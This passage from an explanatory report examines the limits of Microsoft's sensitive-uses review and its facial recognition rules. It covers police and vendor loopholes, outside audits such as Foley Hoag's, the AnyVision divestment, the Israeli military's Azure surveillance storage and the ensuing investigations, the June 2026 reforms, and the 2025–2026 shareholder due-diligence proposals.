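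Microsoft added the rule on mobile cameras in May 2024 to the terms for Azure OpenAI, the service through which it sells access to OpenAI's models. TechRadar's *Microsoft doesn't want police forces using Azure AI for facial recognition* described the change as extending limits on US police to police worldwide. But Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition* reported that the earlier terms had already barred all users from identifying or verifying people by their faces, so it is unclear whether police outside the US lost any use they had been allowed.

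The 2025 code keeps a general ban on identifying people by their faces, except for customers whom Microsoft has approved for modified content filtering or abuse monitoring. Read literally, the ban would also forbid the face identification that approved Azure Face customers pay for. Microsoft presumably wrote the ban for generative AI and did not adjust it when merging three separate codes into one.

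Federal agencies are the clearest gap in the United States. The code's US police ban covers only state and local police, so it does not apply to the FBI or the Drug Enforcement Administration. The contract uses the broader phrase "a police department in the United States" and does not specify whether that includes federal agencies. Microsoft's earlier *Code of conduct for Azure AI Vision Face API* also used the broader phrase, so the current code is narrower than the one it replaced. Federal agencies still have to follow the mobile-camera rule and the list of approved uses.

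Police outside the United States can apply for Azure Face. The consent rule seems to prohibit a system like the one Microsoft refused to put on cameras across a foreign capital. The Transparency Note is less strict: it tells customers to "avoid" ongoing surveillance and says police use should be prohibited "except in narrow circumstances". A foreign police force could still seek approval to identify a suspect in custody, and Microsoft would have to judge whether the country's courts are fair and independent.

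Software vendors create another gap. The contract forbids customers to resell Azure services, but they can build products on them for other organisations if they make sure those organisations follow the terms. Since April 2023, approved vendors have been able to issue access tokens that let their clients use restricted Face features without going through Microsoft's formal approval process. The US police ban still applies to those clients, but Microsoft relies on the vendor to know who they are and what they are doing.

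The rules also cover only certain products. The code extends to other companies' models that Microsoft offers through its Foundry catalogue. It does not cover a police department that rents ordinary Azure servers and installs another company's facial recognition on them, because the department is using neither Azure Face nor a Microsoft AI service. Smith acknowledged this gap in 2018, and the limits on Azure Face do not close it.

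## How outsiders have judged the process

No outsider appears to have published an audit of individual sensitive-uses reviews. Researchers have interviewed people who ran Aether, a law firm has assessed some of Microsoft's government business, and journalists and investors have examined deals that went wrong. Most who looked at Microsoft's written rules approved of them, but the usual complaint is that outsiders can't see how the company applies them.

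### Can outsiders check it?

Jessica Cussins Newman of UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published a case study of Aether in 2020. For her research, she interviewed Microsoft leaders, including Horvitz, according to VentureBeat's *How Microsoft, OpenAI, and OECD are putting AI ethics principles into practice*. She described the committee's structure in more detail than Microsoft had, and counted seven working groups, while the company's booklet lists six. She also reported that Aether had helped write Microsoft's internal policy on Defense Department contracts and helped decide how a federal prison could use facial recognition.

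Newman linked Aether to a particular facial recognition decision three years before Microsoft credited the review with the California refusal. The prison in her account may be the one Smith mentioned at Stanford, though the news report of his talk does not call it federal. Her account relies at least partly on the people who ran the committee, so it is weak independent confirmation. She thought Aether showed the need for ethical leadership from the top, but cautioned that other organisations should not necessarily copy it. VentureBeat did not report her finding any specific faults in the committee.

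The World Economic Forum published its study of Microsoft in 2021 with the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University. The researchers compared the company with a list of good practices that the center had drawn up in 2018, and found that Microsoft had adopted, or begun to adopt, most of them. They praised the role-playing games that help engineers imagine how a product could hurt people, and one product team for writing responsible AI into its members' performance goals. Their summary lists four lessons for other companies. It mentions no failings at Microsoft and doesn't specify which internal records the researchers saw.

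The center announced the study under the headline *Ethics Center, WEF, Microsoft Partner to Model Responsible Tech*. Working with the company is a reasonable way to learn what tools it has, but someone would have to read the case files to find out whether its reviewers make good decisions.

The law firm Foley Hoag had broader access when preparing *A Human Rights Impact Assessment of Microsoft's Enterprise Cloud and AI Technologies* (2023), which Microsoft commissioned and paid for after shareholders raised concerns about the company's sales to police and immigration authorities. The assessors read internal documents, visited headquarters for three days and interviewed more than fifty people, including eleven senior executives. They did not review specific contracts, and they left out military customers after Microsoft objected that including them would make the study too broad. Their chapter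 on Microsoft's policies has one paragraph on Aether and does not examine how sensitive-uses decisions are made.

Foley Hoag called Microsoft a human rights leader among technology companies. The advocacy groups it interviewed had no complaints about particular policies, but they thought that the policies were disconnected from the company's practices and that Microsoft told the public too little about what it did. Foley Hoag noticed that the lack of information made these groups more suspicious of everything else the company said.

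Critics of corporate ethics programs use the term "ethics washing" for those that mainly protect a company's reputation. The sensitive-uses review is open to that charge because Microsoft chooses which cases the public hears about. It has described its refusal in the California case several times, and a refusal reflects better on the company than an approval that went badly.

There are good reasons for some secrecy. Foley Hoag noted that contracts contain Microsoft's proprietary information and details that customers consider confidential. Reviewers may also write more frankly about a risky project, and customers may be more open about their plans, if they expect their words to stay private.

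These reasons justify withholding names and contract terms, but not the number of refusals. Microsoft's training module already describes the review of a police and prison case in some detail without identifying the customer. The company could also let an outside auditor read a sample of files under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the conclusions. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* (June 2026) says the company has a strong record of public reporting and points to its annual reports on human rights and responsible AI. Those reports describe the process and a few chosen examples, which is not enough to answer the charge.

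### Does it reach everything Microsoft does?

Microsoft designed the sensitive-uses review for AI that it builds or deploys. Three disputes about facial recognition and related research involved an investment, a sales pitch and academic papers, and no such review is publicly known to have taken place in any of them.

In June 2019 Microsoft's venture capital fund, M12, joined a $74 million investment in AnyVision, an Israeli facial recognition company. That October, NBC News reported that the Israeli military was using AnyVision's technology to watch Palestinians in the West Bank. AnyVision had pledged to follow Microsoft's facial recognition principles, so Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to find out whether AnyVision had broken the pledge. Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, led the audit.

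The auditors reported in March 2020 that AnyVision's technology was in use at checkpoints between Israel and the West Bank but did not power a mass surveillance program there. They could not substantiate a breach. Microsoft still decided to sell its stake and stop making minority investments in companies that sell facial recognition, because a minority shareholder has too little control over how such a company uses sensitive technology.

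The audit cleared AnyVision of the most serious allegation, but if Microsoft had built a checkpoint system itself, the system would have needed a sensitive-uses review because free movement is one of the rights in the criteria. As an investor, Microsoft could profit from a use that its own engineers would have had to submit for review. The 2020 decision ended that possibility for minority stakes in facial recognition companies.

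Microsoft tried to sell facial recognition to the US Drug Enforcement Administration while Aether was still setting up its review, and the agency does not appear to have bought the product. Employees have to submit a sensitive project before it goes ahead, so sales staff can pitch first and ask for a review once the customer is interested. Foley Hoag reported that Microsoft generally defends working with controversial agencies by arguing that, in a functioning democracy, it can influence an agency more by keeping it as a customer. That argument supports selling with conditions, but it isn't evidence that anyone had considered conditions for the drug agency.

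In April 2019, the Financial Times reported that Microsoft researchers in Beijing had written three papers with academics connected to the National University of Defense Technology, which China's military runs. One paper described how to reconstruct a person's surroundings from a picture of their face. Critics, including Senator Marco Rubio, said such work could help the Chinese government with surveillance and censorship. Microsoft replied that its scientists do basic research with scholars around the world, that the work complied with US and local law, and that the company publishes the results for everyone's benefit.

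None of this shows that Microsoft supplied a facial recognition system to the Chinese military. The sensitive-uses criteria are also a poor fit for basic research, because a published method has no particular customer and often no particular use. But the review's main protection is that Microsoft can refuse to sell a product, for example to a police force, and publication removes that protection because anyone can use a published method.

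Outsiders also disagree about how much responsibility Microsoft has for systems it did help to build. It worked with the New York Police Department on the Domain Awareness System, which dates from 2012, before the review existed, and combines cameras, licence plate readers and radiation sensors. Foley Hoag judged Microsoft's role under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Under these principles, a company that contributes to an abuse should help to repair the harm, while one that is only "directly linked" to it should try to reduce further harm. Foley Hoag concluded that Microsoft was at most directly linked to any abuses involving the New York system, though it called the question close. It compared supplying a general cloud platform to supplying parts for a bridge.

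*Microsoft's 2023 HRIA Misses the Mark on Expectations for the Tech Sector*, by the investor advocacy group Open MIC, rejected the comparison between Microsoft and a bridge builder's supplier. It argued that the assessors had overlooked UN guidance written for technology companies. One factor in that guidance is whether a company knew, or should have known, about a risk and did nothing. Open MIC's argument is stronger than the assessors' where Microsoft adapts a product for a known customer, because a bridge builder's supplier rarely helps design the bridge. The guidance also gives Microsoft another reason to keep reviews private, since a record that reviewers had predicted an abuse would be evidence that the company knew of the risk.

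### Does it catch misuse after a sale?

The best-documented case of misuse after a sale concerns cloud storage, not facial recognition, and nothing public connects it to an Aether decision. In early 2025 news organisations reported that the Israeli military was using Azure and Microsoft's AI services in the war in Gaza. Microsoft (2025) responded in May with the results of an internal review and extra fact-finding by an outside firm. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees, read documents and found no evidence that the military had used the technology to harm people or had broken Microsoft's terms.

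On August 6, 2025, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft opened a second review and again hired Covington & Burling, the firm that had audited AnyVision. On September 25, Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled specific storage and AI services for a unit in Israel's defence ministry. The investigators had found evidence supporting "elements" of The Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands.

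Investors describe the finding more strongly than Microsoft does. Their 2026 shareholder proposal, published by the Catholic social justice group IPJC, says Microsoft confirmed that its cloud held mass surveillance data on Palestinians. Microsoft's investigators looked only at business records, such as accounts, internal documents and emails, because the company does not open customers' files in this kind of investigation. They could see that the ministry used the storage, but not what was in it. Microsoft still considered the evidence strong enough to disable some of the ministry's services, though it kept supplying others. It then discussed the decision with the ministry and gave it a chance to show that its use of the disabled services was allowed.

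The rule against opening customers' files helps explain why the first review missed this. Microsoft had also warned in May that it could not see what customers did on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds, but neither limit applied because the recordings were reportedly on Azure. The rule is not the whole explanation, since the second review followed it too and still found evidence in Microsoft's own records. The main difference was that investigators now had precise allegations to check. Smith thanked The Guardian for its reporting and said some of the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft could not access.

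The sensitive-uses review would probably not have caught it either, because a customer that rents ordinary storage is not asking Microsoft to build or deploy an AI system. The yearly check under the Responsible AI Standard covers whether a Microsoft system has acquired new uses, not what each customer does with it. Facial recognition has the same weakness, since under Limited Access Microsoft depends heavily on customers to describe their use truthfully.

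#### The June 2026 measures

After the investigation Covington suggested improvements, and in June 2026 Microsoft announced work in five areas:

- **Contracts.** Improve the checks it makes before signing national security contracts.
- **Security clearances.** Re-examine how it manages clearances in some countries outside the United States, and make sure employees understand the requirements.
- **Changing circumstances.** Periodically review how its policies apply when a project grows or a conflict begins, and reconsider what should trigger extra human rights due diligence.
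- **Guidance.** Teach employees how the rules on acceptable use work in practice and when to escalate a question.
- **Reporting.** Let employees report concerns about how Microsoft develops or deploys technology, anonymously if they wish.

The last measure, a reporting channel called Trusted Technology Review, was already in place. GeekWire reported that Smith announced it when he also promised stronger checks before contracts. A Trusted Technology group runs the channel and passes reports to other teams. Foley Hoag had advised Microsoft in 2023, more than two years before the company acted, to add human rights options to the same reporting portal.

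Microsoft's June 2026 summary does not mention Aether or the sensitive-uses review. The two processes share some rules, since the ministry had to follow the Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct, which also limits facial recognition. Microsoft promises "clearer escalation pathways" between its expert teams, which could include the sensitive-uses reviewers. But it does not explain when a human rights concern about a customer should lead to a sensitive-uses review, or whether the reviewers hear about customers who worry human rights staff.

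The sensitive-uses review and Microsoft's human rights due diligence seem to work differently. The review has written criteria and a central submission tool. Foley Hoag found that Microsoft had few standard procedures for identifying and escalating human rights risks in general, and relied on legal staff attached to each business group to notice them. Microsoft's planned work on triggers and escalation would make human rights due diligence more like the sensitive-uses review.

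#### The response from campaigners and investors

Rights groups wanted Microsoft to go further. In October 2025 Human Rights Watch published a letter, also signed by Amnesty International and others, asking the company to suspend all business that contributed to serious abuses by the Israeli military and other government bodies (*Israel/Palestine*, 2025). In May 2026, after the reported departure of Microsoft's head in Israel, the digital rights group EFF thought Microsoft had responded better than Google and Amazon, but wanted to know exactly what the investigation had found and which services Microsoft had suspended. It also complained that the public had to guess whether the departure was connected to the investigation.

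The June summary did not satisfy investors. *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper*, published by Investor Advocates for Social Justice on October 26, 2026, calls Microsoft's response reactive and narrow. It objects that the company did not accept responsibility for harm, offer a remedy, set deadlines for its reforms or disclose whether the military used the surveillance data to choose targets. It also says the summary did not explain the investigation's methods. That is only partly fair, because Microsoft did say who investigated and what kind of records they used, but not how they searched them.

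Some investors doubt that employees will trust Microsoft's new reporting channel. The company fired four workers in 2025 after protests over its business with Israel, and Investor Advocates for Social Justice argued that this could discourage others from speaking up. Microsoft said at the time that the workers had seriously breached company policy, and its rules prohibit retaliation against people who report concerns.

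Their complaint extends beyond Israel to Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the agency behind the 2018 controversy, which reportedly tripled its reliance on Microsoft's cloud in the second half of 2025. According to the proposal that IPJC published, Microsoft has said it does not believe the agency uses the cloud for mass surveillance. The company doesn't routinely look at what customers store, so it bases that belief on what it has been told or can infer.

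Shareholders first voted on the due diligence proposal on December 5, 2025. It asked the board to report on how well Microsoft prevents, identifies and addresses customers' misuse of its AI and cloud products. The proposal failed (Combs, 2025, *Microsoft shareholders reject Gaza-related human rights review proposal*), with 26.34% of votes in favour, according to PRI's *Report on Human Rights Due Diligence at Microsoft Corporation*. GeekWire reported that a separate proposal about data centres in Saudi Arabia and countries with similar human rights records won more than 27%.

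Microsoft's board and Glass Lewis, a firm that advises shareholders, had recommended voting against the due diligence proposal. ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, and the investor network JLens opposed it as an attempt to single out Israel. The resolution covers misuse by any customer, although Israel is the main example in its supporting argument. Microsoft says it already conducts due diligence continuously and usually hires outside experts for formal assessments.

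The Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, a Catholic order, filed the proposal again for 2026 with 55 other shareholders. Together they hold more than $300 million in Microsoft shares, compared with $80 million for the previous year's group. The vote is due on December 8, 2026. The proposal is a request, so Microsoft would not have to publish the report even if a majority voted for it. The proposal also does not ask specifically for an account of the sensitive-uses review.
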